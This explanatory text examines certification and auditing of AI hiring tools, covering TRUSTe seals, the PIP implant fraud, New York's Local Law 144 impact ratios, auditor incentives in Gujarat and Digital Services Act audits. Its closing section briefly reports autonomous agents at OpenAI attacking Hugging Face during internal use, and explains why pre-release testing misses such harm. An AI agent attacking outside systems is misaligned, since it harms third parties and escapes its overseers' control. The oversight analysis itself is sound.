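A certificate is voluntary, so its value depends on who applies as well as on how strict the examination is. Suppose 600 of 1,000 vendors of hiring tools are sound, meaning their tools perform as their documents claim. Sound vendors often have loyal customers and little need for a certificate, so only 30% apply. Among unsound vendors, 60% apply because they have trouble winning customers without one. The examination passes 90% of the sound applicants and half of the unsound ones.

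| | Sound vendors | Unsound vendors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 400 |
| Apply | 180 | 240 |
| Pass | 162 | 120 |

Of the 282 certified vendors, 162 (57%) are sound, compared with 61% of the 718 vendors without a certificate and 60% of all vendors. A certificate is therefore a slightly bad sign, even though sound applicants are much more likely than unsound ones to pass the examination.

If a stricter examination passes only 10% of unsound applicants, 24 of them obtain the certificate, and 162 of the 186 certified vendors, or 87%, are sound. By Bayes' theorem, a certificate raises the probability that its holder is sound only if sound vendors hold it at a higher rate than unsound ones. In the first case, 27% of sound vendors hold it (30% apply and 90% of those pass), compared with 30% of unsound vendors (60% apply and 50% of those pass). At these application rates, the examination must pass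 fewer than 45% of unsound applicants for the certificate to give a buyer any evidence that a vendor is sound.

Making the certificate compulsory also helps. If all 1,000 vendors had to apply and the examination stayed just as lax, 540 sound and 200 unsound vendors would pass, so 73% of certified vendors would be sound. Voluntary schemes therefore need stricter examiners than compulsory ones, but a strict voluntary scheme may struggle to attract applicants and the fees they pay.

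The problem has occurred in practice. In the 2000s many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites, counted the junk mail that followed and tested their downloads for spyware. Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail. He published an extended version as *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

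TRUSTe relied mainly on what websites applying for its seal said about themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its first members were reputable and gave the seal a good name, which later members could benefit from. Assuming that sites' behaviour did not change over the period, the share of TRUSTe members that failed SiteAdvisor's tests rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 eight years later.

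A rival seal from BBBOnLine required more detailed checks, and only three of its 287 sites in the sample failed. These numbers are too small to prove the seal was better than none, but the result fits the rule. The checks also caused a backlog, and the scheme, which had attracted few applicants, later closed to new ones.

TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. The failure rate is no defence, because a scheme can reject 12% of applicants and still attract mostly bad ones. The required changes are a stronger defence. Edelman's comparison of sites with and without a seal shows what a visitor could infer from the seal, but he did not compare the same sites before and after certification, so some may have improved and still been worse than average. His test also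 covered spam and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's rules for websites did not restrict, and he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But his doubts about TRUSTe's checks gained support in 2014, when the US Federal Trade Commission found that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and 2013.

### Labels make people more trusting

Visitors evidently found the seals persuasive, since websites paid for them. AI labels seem to have a similar effect. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and sex. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about a label with 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability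 and fair treatment of users, and rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

All participants gave their ratings without the label first, and there was no comparison group, so some may have raised their ratings because the researchers plainly expected them to. The cases were also hypothetical. A real applicant may ignore a label next to a "submit" button, or have no choice about using the system.

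The AI systems in the survey did not exist, so the higher ratings cannot have reflected any difference in quality. The same label on a tool that ranks carers low would presumably have raised trust just as much. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also misread parts of the label. Eleven of the 12 found that "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two thought so of "fair user interaction", the heading closest to what an applicant would want to know.

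The interviewees wanted an independent body to award the label, but *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed views on whether companies should certify themselves or leave it to a third party. The paper also describes a trade-off between simple and complex labels. A single seal is easy to understand but hides weak points that a label with ten figures would show, though few people read such a detailed label.

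A certifier that advertises a rise in customers' trust has shown that its seal is useful for marketing. To show that the seal also protects people, it would need evidence that certified companies behave better, and preferably that certification is the reason.

### Whether certified companies behave better

ISO/IEC 42001 is probably too new for good studies of its effects, but older management-system standards have been studied. David Levine and Michael Toffel, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), compared companies in California that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters survived longer, and their sales, employment and payrolls grew faster. They became somewhat more likely to report no injuries, but the total cost of injuries did not change. Certification was therefore associated with commercial success, but there was little evidence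 that it benefited people who were not the standard's main concern.

The environmental results are more encouraging. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, examined more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the study accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), by Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, found that certified facilities differed in how thoroughly they applied the standard in daily work. Those that applied it well had better environmental results than those that applied it superficially, though both could show customers the same certificate.

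Research on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has often looked at financial outcomes. Carol Hsu, Tawei Wang and Ang Lu (2016) found that certification had no significant effect on companies' financial performance. Even a clear rise in profits would not have shown that data theft had fallen. Counting security breaches would not easily solve this, because companies often keep them quiet and a certified company may detect more of them.

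Hospitals allow a more direct test because deaths are hard to hide. Miranda Lam and colleagues (2018) compared about 4,400 American hospitals, some accredited by private organisations and others inspected by state agencies. Among patients treated for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at the accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that chance could explain. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer patients. Both groups underwent some inspection, so the study cannot show how hospitals would perform without any.

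None of these researchers could assign certificates at random, so better companies may have been more eager to get them. With that caveat, certification seems to help when the standard addresses the harm directly and managers use it in daily work. For the CV-ranking tool, this favours a certificate whose auditors examine how the ranking treats applicants over one that mainly covers meetings and documents.

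### The PIP breast implants

All these studies assume that companies show auditors roughly what they do. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its auditors. For years it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and about 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system as a notified body, and the implants carried the CE marking.

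According to the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the business records or had an implant examined. PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors came and show them paperwork for the approved gel. Checking the invoices would have exposed the fraud, because PIP bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after doctors had reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

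In *Schmitt* (2017), the court held that EU law at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but the body had to act if it had evidence that a product might not comply. The EU has since tightened the rules, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

A vendor could deceive an auditor even more easily than PIP did, because it can swap software in a minute. It could demonstrate a careful version of the CV-ranking tool and run another for customers. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who examines the vendor's procedures at its office would see nothing wrong. To catch the fraud, someone would have to submit test CVs through an employer's ordinary account, without warning, and compare the results with those in the vendor's file. Such tests cost little, and a certifier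 could make them a contractual condition of the certificate.

### Certifying results instead of procedures

Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy, a certificate with several levels. They rated ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and Canada's questionnaire, and found that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects. The lowest level of their certificate would rest on evidence that responsible companies already collect, such as test results and incident records, and higher levels would need progressively stronger proof of good results in real use. The examination would still cover procedures, but they would no longer be enough for certification.

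This makes sense in terms of the selection problem, because an unsound vendor can buy good procedures from a consultant but cannot as easily produce a ranking that finds good applicants. If an examination of results passed only 10% of unsound vendors and wrongly failed half of the sound ones that applied, 90 of the 114 certified vendors would still be sound, or 79%, compared with 57% under the lax examination of procedures.

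Measuring the results is difficult. Suppose that 8% of the applicants an employer rejected under its old method deserved an interview, and a vendor claims its tool reduces this to 5%. The certifier needs about 1,050 rejected CVs from each method to detect that difference reliably. If two recruiters each spend three minutes on every CV, the review takes 210 hours of work. A vendor with hundreds of customers can do this once a year, but an employer with ten vacancies cannot. A small vendor might also have too few applications to show that its tool is better, even if it is.

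Results also depend on how each employer uses the tool, so a certificate earned at a company that reads the top hundred CVs is weak evidence of how the tool would perform at a company that reads the top twenty. The certificate would need to expire when the vendor changes the model substantially. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit, since employers may care about hours saved while the 1,500 applicants whose CVs nobody reads care about a fair chance. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want the affected communities to help define the benefit, but they do not specify how to settle a conflict between employers and applicants.

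They cite LEED, an American scheme that rates green buildings at four levels, as an example of turning many measurements into a grade that non-experts can use, but its results are also a warning. Guy Newsham, Sandra Mancini and Benjamin Birt (2009) compared the measured energy use of 100 LEED buildings with that of similar conventional ones. On average the LEED buildings used 18% to 39% less energy per unit of floor area, but roughly a third used more than their counterparts, and a building's certificate level had little relation to its energy use. LEED had awarded points largely for design features and predicted savings. A tiered AI certificate would repeat this mistake if vendors could reach a high level with forecasts, or offset poor treatment of carers with points for transparency.

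Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that buyers may not care with the example of SOC 2, an auditing standard for data security that no law required but that spread because large customers began to demand it from suppliers. The same could happen with hiring tools if employers expect lawsuits, but governments have more reason than employers to ask how the tools affect applicants. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance goals.

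A certifier could begin with a narrower claim than overall benefit. For the CV-ranking tool, it could certify that version 4 wrongly rejected no more than 5% of good applicants in a random sample when used for warehouse jobs by employers who read the top fifty CVs. The certificate would give separate figures for carers, women and people over fifty. Employers could compare such figures between vendors, and an employer who reads only the top twenty CVs would know that the certificate does not cover their use of the tool.

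## Auditing systems in use

After using the CV-ranking tool for a year, the employer has records of about 2,000 real applicants, and an auditor can find out what happened to them. An audit of a system in use examines results, unlike a certification audit, which mostly examines how a company is managed.

### From the question to the follow-up

The auditor starts with a question specific enough to answer with evidence. "Is the tool fair?" is too vague. The auditor can use the employer's records to check whether women who applied for warehouse jobs last year reached the top fifty as often as men, and test CVs to check whether a career gap lowers an applicant's score.

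She then sets the criteria that define a failing result. They can come from a law, a standard or the contract between the vendor and the employer. She should write them down before she sees any data, because there are dozens of ways to compare two groups and the tool will probably look good on some of them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) mention a similar danger, that auditors pick the data or model version that gives the most flattering figures.

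Choosing an auditor involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence. Internal auditors know where the records are and can check the system every month, but the company they audit pays their salaries. An outside firm is more independent, though it usually wants its contract renewed. Researchers and journalists can publish what they like, but most see only what any customer or applicant sees. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) is a rare case of independent research using inside data. The hiring-software company pymetrics gave the researchers the results of about four million applications and agreed not to edit, restrict or veto their research. In return, they agreed to keep its proprietary information confidential.

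After the tests, the auditor writes a report covering her findings, the access she had and anything she could not examine. For each fault, she notes who must correct it and by when. Six months later she repeats the failed tests with new CVs, because the vendor may have adjusted the tool to handle the old ones.

### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays hidden |
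|---|---|---|
| Outputs: she submits invented CVs and reads the scores | Whether a four-year gap lowers the score of an otherwise identical CV | How real applicants fare, and why the score falls |
| Records of real applications and decisions | How many men and women reached the top fifty for each job | Often, whether the tool, the recruiters or the mix of applicants caused a difference |
| The model and its training data | Which inputs drive the score, and what past decisions the tool learned from | What recruiters do with the ranking |
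| Staff and internal documents | Whether anyone reads low-ranked CVs, and which complaints managers ignored | Whatever staff conceal or never noticed |

Suppose the auditor submits 200 pairs of warehouse CVs, each pair identical except for a four-year gap in one CV. In 170 pairs the CV with the gap scores lower, by nine points on average. This is good evidence that the tool penalises gaps. She can't tell from this test whether the penalty kept any real carer out of the top fifty, because that depends on who else applied.

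Relying on one kind of access can mislead auditors, as research on pymetrics shows. The company has applicants play online games and recommends people whose play resembles that of an employer's existing staff. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid large differences between groups. Bommasani and colleagues, with access to the results for real applicants, found large racial differences in a substantial minority of jobs. Both findings can be correct, because a model may produce similar results across groups in its training data but not among the people who apply for a particular job.

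Vendors often refuse to let auditors examine their models because competitors could learn from what is revealed. An auditor can address much of this concern by working on the vendor's computers and signing a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement lets her publish her findings on how the model treats applicants.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the rule, Local Law 144 of 2021, since 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The auditor must be independent, and examines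 differences by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations such as Black women. The audit does not cover age or disability.

The law's central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the vendor sells its CV-ranking tool to a company in New York. In a year, 1,000 men and 500 women apply, and 200 men and 75 women advance to the next stage. The selection rate is 200/1,000 = 0.20 for men and 75/500 = 0.15 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75.

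In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is customarily a reason to investigate. This "four-fifths rule" comes from federal guidelines on employment discrimination. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against such discrimination, calls it only a rule of thumb. The company would have reached exactly 0.8 if it had selected five more women, so the threshold can hardly separate fair tools from unfair ones.

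Local Law 144 requires every company it covers to publish its ratio but sets no pass mark, so a company that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the city's lawmakers expected publicity and the fear of lawsuits to discourage discrimination.

### Small samples, missing data and pooled results

A low ratio can arise by chance. To check for this, statisticians divide the difference between the two selection rates by the typical size of a chance difference. The overall selection rate in the example is 275/1,500 = 0.183, which gives

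z = (0.20 − 0.15) / √(0.183 × 0.817 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) = 2.36.

A value above 1.96 means that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time. The company therefore has a real difference to explain, but the calculation doesn't show whether the cause is bias in the tool or, say, a job requirement that fewer women meet.

If 20 of 100 men and 6 of 40 women succeed, the ratio is again 0.75, but z is only 0.69, and one more successful woman would raise the ratio to 0.875. Figures for small groups can therefore be alarming or reassuring largely by chance. The city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless figures, but it often removes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders from the published results.

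Applicants who don't state their sex or race also make selection rates uncertain, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated by how much. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom advanced, and the group of *x* other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be as low as *s*/(*n* + *x*) or as high as (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example, 100 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere from 75/600 = 12.5% to 175/600 = 29.2%, which is 0.63 to 1.46 times the men's 20%. These extremes are very unlikely, because they assume that all the unknown applicants are women and had the same result, but publishing the ratio of 0.75 without a range makes it look far more exact than it is.

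Pooling can hide differences completely. The city lets auditors combine applications for different jobs, and from several employers that use the same tool.

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Warehouse jobs | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 1.0 |

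Bommasani and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in the pymetrics data. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applications, a ratio of 0.90. They then examined 772 jobs separately, each with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. In 10.6% of these jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, even after correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce. These jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. About 60% of all applicants had not stated their race, so the researchers expect that they underestimated the problem. They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each job.

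The city's measure is also a poor fit for the CV-ranking tool because recruiters read only the top fifty CVs. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 120 men and 80 women apply for a vacancy, and 60 men and 40 women score above the median. That is half of each group, so the ratio is 1. But if the top fifty CVs come from 38 men and 12 women, the rates at that cut-off are 32% for men and 15% for women, and the ratio is 0.47. An audit that follows the city's method exactly would miss this gap.

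### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded in the first months. In autumn 2023, a team of 155 students searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants, with only 11 employers publishing both.

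An employer with no published audit may still have obeyed the law. It may not use an automated tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and kept the result private. It may have emailed the notice to applicants, or placed the documents where the students could not find them. Some of these are breaches and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

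The uncertainty comes from the law's definition of a covered tool, which must replace human discretion or "substantially assist" it. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. The employer with the CV-ranking tool might argue that its recruiters choose freely among the top fifty. That argument is weak, because the score alone decides who is in the top fifty, but an applicant doesn't know how many CVs recruiters read. Of the 26 employers that replied to the team, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

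So the 18 audits cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate, although later authors sometimes do so. Galdón-Clavell (2026), for instance, describes all 391 employers in *Applied and Filtered* as "covered employers", though nobody could establish that they all were. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse work.

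An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published audit as evidence could cost far more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

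Lawmakers could remove most of the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a statement, even if only to declare that it uses no such tool. An inspector could then check the statement, and a false one would be a clear breach.

### What the published audits contain

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024 and reported that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings aren't directly comparable, because the first counts individual ratios and the second counts audits. An audit that reports thirty ratios is included in the 53% even if only one of them is below 0.8. The second collection was also larger and covered a longer period.

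Employers with good results are more likely to publish, so neither figure describes hiring tools in general. Auditors interviewed for the companion study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group.

The audits also have problems that their figures don't show. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might have been below 0.8 under an extreme assumption about these applicants, compared with 28% if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones. Some audits used invented applicants, and at least one took its applicants' scores from a random number generator, so its results contained no information about the tool. Others reported results identical to those in another employer's audit. Because the city lets employers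 pool their data, readers often could not tell how many of an employer's own applicants were in its audit.

It took the researchers hundreds of hours to find and copy the documents. The city keeps no register, employers put audits in different parts of their websites, and some replaced the old audit with a new one at the same address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, in a format that software can read. For the CV-ranking tool, a useful report would contain:

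- the version of the tool, the date the employer began using it, and the period and jobs covered
- for each job, how many people in each group applied and advanced, and how many applicants were of unknown group
- the ratio at the cut-off recruiters really use, with the range that chance and missing data allow
- what access the auditor had, who paid her, and what the vendor changed after the previous audit

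Wright and colleagues observed that none of the audits in the 2023 collection explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Perhaps no table of ratios could explain that much. Applicants' associations, journalists and lawyers could make good use of the list above, and are more likely than individual applicants to read it.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published report 2024-N-6 in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the report called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving, for example, the auditor's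 independence, the data and how the company posted its results.

The comparison shows that the city's reviewers were lenient or careless. It cannot measure how many employers ignored the law altogether, because all 32 companies had published something.

The city relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested that system by calling the city's 311 information line about hiring tools. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article by an IT company, reports that nine of the twelve calls never reached DCWP and that there were two complaints in two years. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer she was complaining about. Twelve calls are too few to give an exact failure rate, but enough to show that the system didn't work.

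DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But having few complaints is poor evidence of compliance when complaints are misdirected and applicants rarely know that software ranked them. The agency's argument that it lacked the means to enforce the law was stronger. Its then commissioner told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

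Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells Local Law 144 audits, report that the city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised better handling of complaints, technical help from its technology office, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

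The agency became much more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's plans for AI emphasize enforcing existing laws. But the cases in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concerned delivery workers' pay and illegal fees at employment agencies. As of early December 2026, the city appears not to have announced a penalty under Local Law 144.

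Even without penalties, the law had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers avoided automated tools altogether. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires an audit of the recruiters who replaced the software.

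### Following applicants through the whole process

A hiring tool is usually one step among several, and an audit of that step alone can miss what happens before and after it. Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, examined the entire process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer reports a vacancy, an agency analyst chooses search terms, uses the commercial software TalentClue to search for candidates and draws up a shortlist. The employer then chooses from the shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

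Overall, women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when the audit examined the shortlists by type of job, men and women no longer seemed to do equally well.

| Jobs | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
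| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

With so many candidates, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gaps in the first three rows. But the data did not include qualifications or experience, and the sex of 24% of candidates was missing. The audit also could not separate the effect of the software from that of the analysts. The vendor had not told the agency or the auditor how TalentClue matches and ranks people, and the agency kept no record of the search terms or the reasons for shortlisting decisions. Analysts could filter candidates by age and sex, and nobody recorded when they did.

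The audit also found that people aged 55 and over, 15.6% of the city's workforce, were absent from the data. They may never have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have deleted their records. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with official labour statistics because an audit that only compares selection rates cannot detect that a group is missing from the data.

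The gap between men and women on the shortlists shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while both were shortlisted less often. A single audit would have found a serious problem if done in 2017 and a small one if done in 2022. Galdón-Clavell concludes that employers should monitor such figures continuously between audits. Her firm could profit from that advice, but it is sound and costs little to follow. The employer with the CV-ranking tool could have its software calculate the ratios for each vacancy and alert the compliance officer when the combined quarterly figure falls below an agreed level.

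### Public audits of face analysis

The best-known evidence that audits can change a product comes from an audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The software made almost no mistakes with light-skinned men but many with dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies and sent them the results.

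Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They published the comparison as *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Errors for dark-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had cut their errors sharply, and the gap between groups had narrowed. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, performed about as badly as the named companies had before the first audit. This suggests that the publicity mattered but does not prove it, because Raji and Buolamwini could not assign publicity at random, and nobody knows how Amazon's and Kairos's products had performed a year earlier. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors would use, so they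 may have improved more on those than on other pictures.

The auditors needed only the systems' outputs, because they already knew the right answer for every photograph. Nobody knows the right rank for a CV, but a public audit of CV-ranking tools could still submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap and publish the average penalty for each vendor. Vendors would probably respond if their customers cared. Microsoft's customers had reason to want software that works on everyone, but an employer may not mind a tool that passes over carers, so newspapers and trade unions might have to embarrass the vendors instead.

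### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if the first is strict. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested whether this arrangement corrupts audits. The experiment involved 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required them to have a private firm audit their pollution.

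About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system and hired their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The factories they visited also reduced their pollution. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to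 fear the regulator.

The same conflict of interest exists in AI auditing. An auditor of hiring software depends on her client's goodwill, as the auditors in Gujarat did. In New York, 377 of the 386 early ratios were at least 0.8, although auditors privately said that many tools fall below that. This is not evidence of false reports, because employers who suppress bad audits would produce the same pattern even if every auditor were honest.

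Rechecking might be easier for software audits than for pollution audits. In Gujarat, a second engineer had to measure the chimney on a different day, but a second software auditor can recalculate a ratio from the same records if the first is required to deposit the data and note the version of the tool. New York could have employers pay into a fund, and the city could then assign qualified auditors at random and recheck one audit in ten. The rechecks would raise the total cost by about a tenth.

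However, Gujarat had a numerical limit and a regulator that could close a factory. Local Law 144 sets no limit, so the city would not press an employer to change anything after an honest report of a 0.5 impact ratio. Pollution auditors also agree on what to measure, whereas an auditor of hiring tools can help her client without lying by pooling jobs or choosing a convenient period. Rechecking her arithmetic would not expose this, so the city would have to prescribe the method in much more detail. The researchers also introduced their changes together, so a government that changed only who pays the auditor could not count on the same result.

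### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines how the company meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its recommendation algorithms create for society. The first reports appeared in late 2024. These rules do not apply to hiring software as such, but LinkedIn, where many employers advertise jobs, is large enough to be covered.

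These audits avoid several weaknesses of the New York audits. Coverage depends on a platform's size, so a missing audit is plainly a breach. Auditors have a right to see data, enter premises and get answers from staff. They must give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain in writing what it will change, or why it rejects a recommendation. It then has to publish the audit and its reply, though it may remove confidential passages from the public version.

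The platform still chooses and pays the auditor. The legislators limited the conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result, restricting other business between auditor and platform, and requiring a change of auditor after ten years. These rules are much weaker than the random assignment with rechecks that worked in Gujarat.

The criteria are also vague. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to public debate, but there is no agreed way to measure whether they have. The European Commission's rules for these audits let a platform propose the benchmarks for its own compliance. The auditor must judge whether these benchmarks are appropriate, but an accountant with little experience of recommendation algorithms may find it hard to suggest better ones.

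The Digital Services Act provides one check that doesn't depend on the auditor. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national authority have been able to request internal data from these platforms to study risks to society, and the platforms neither select nor pay them. The AI Act gives researchers no such right for high-risk systems, so anyone who wanted to study the CV-ranking tool this way would need consent from the vendor or the employer, just as the researchers who studied pymetrics needed that company's consent.

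## Checking the developers of the most capable models

Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool replaces its own model with a language model rented from a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An auditor can still submit pairs of CVs and compare the scores. But neither she nor the vendor can find out what data the developer trained the model on, and the developer may replace the model next month. Somebody has to examine the developer to learn more.

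### Why the usual checks fit badly

An auditor of hiring software can define failure in advance because the software has one purpose. Customers use a general-purpose model to write programs, answer medical questions and operate other software, so no list of tests covers everything they might try. Some of the worst possible harms, such as help with building a biological weapon, are unrelated to what most customers want from the model.

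Models also change faster than outsiders can report on them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had on 15 July. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, reviewed one section of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, almost four months after the 15 July date. METR's *Updates*, its list of publications, shows that METR had by then evaluated a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5.

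A model can do harm before it goes on sale, because developers use new models internally first. In 2026 autonomous agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. A check just before sale, like the AI Act's conformity assessment, would have come too late.

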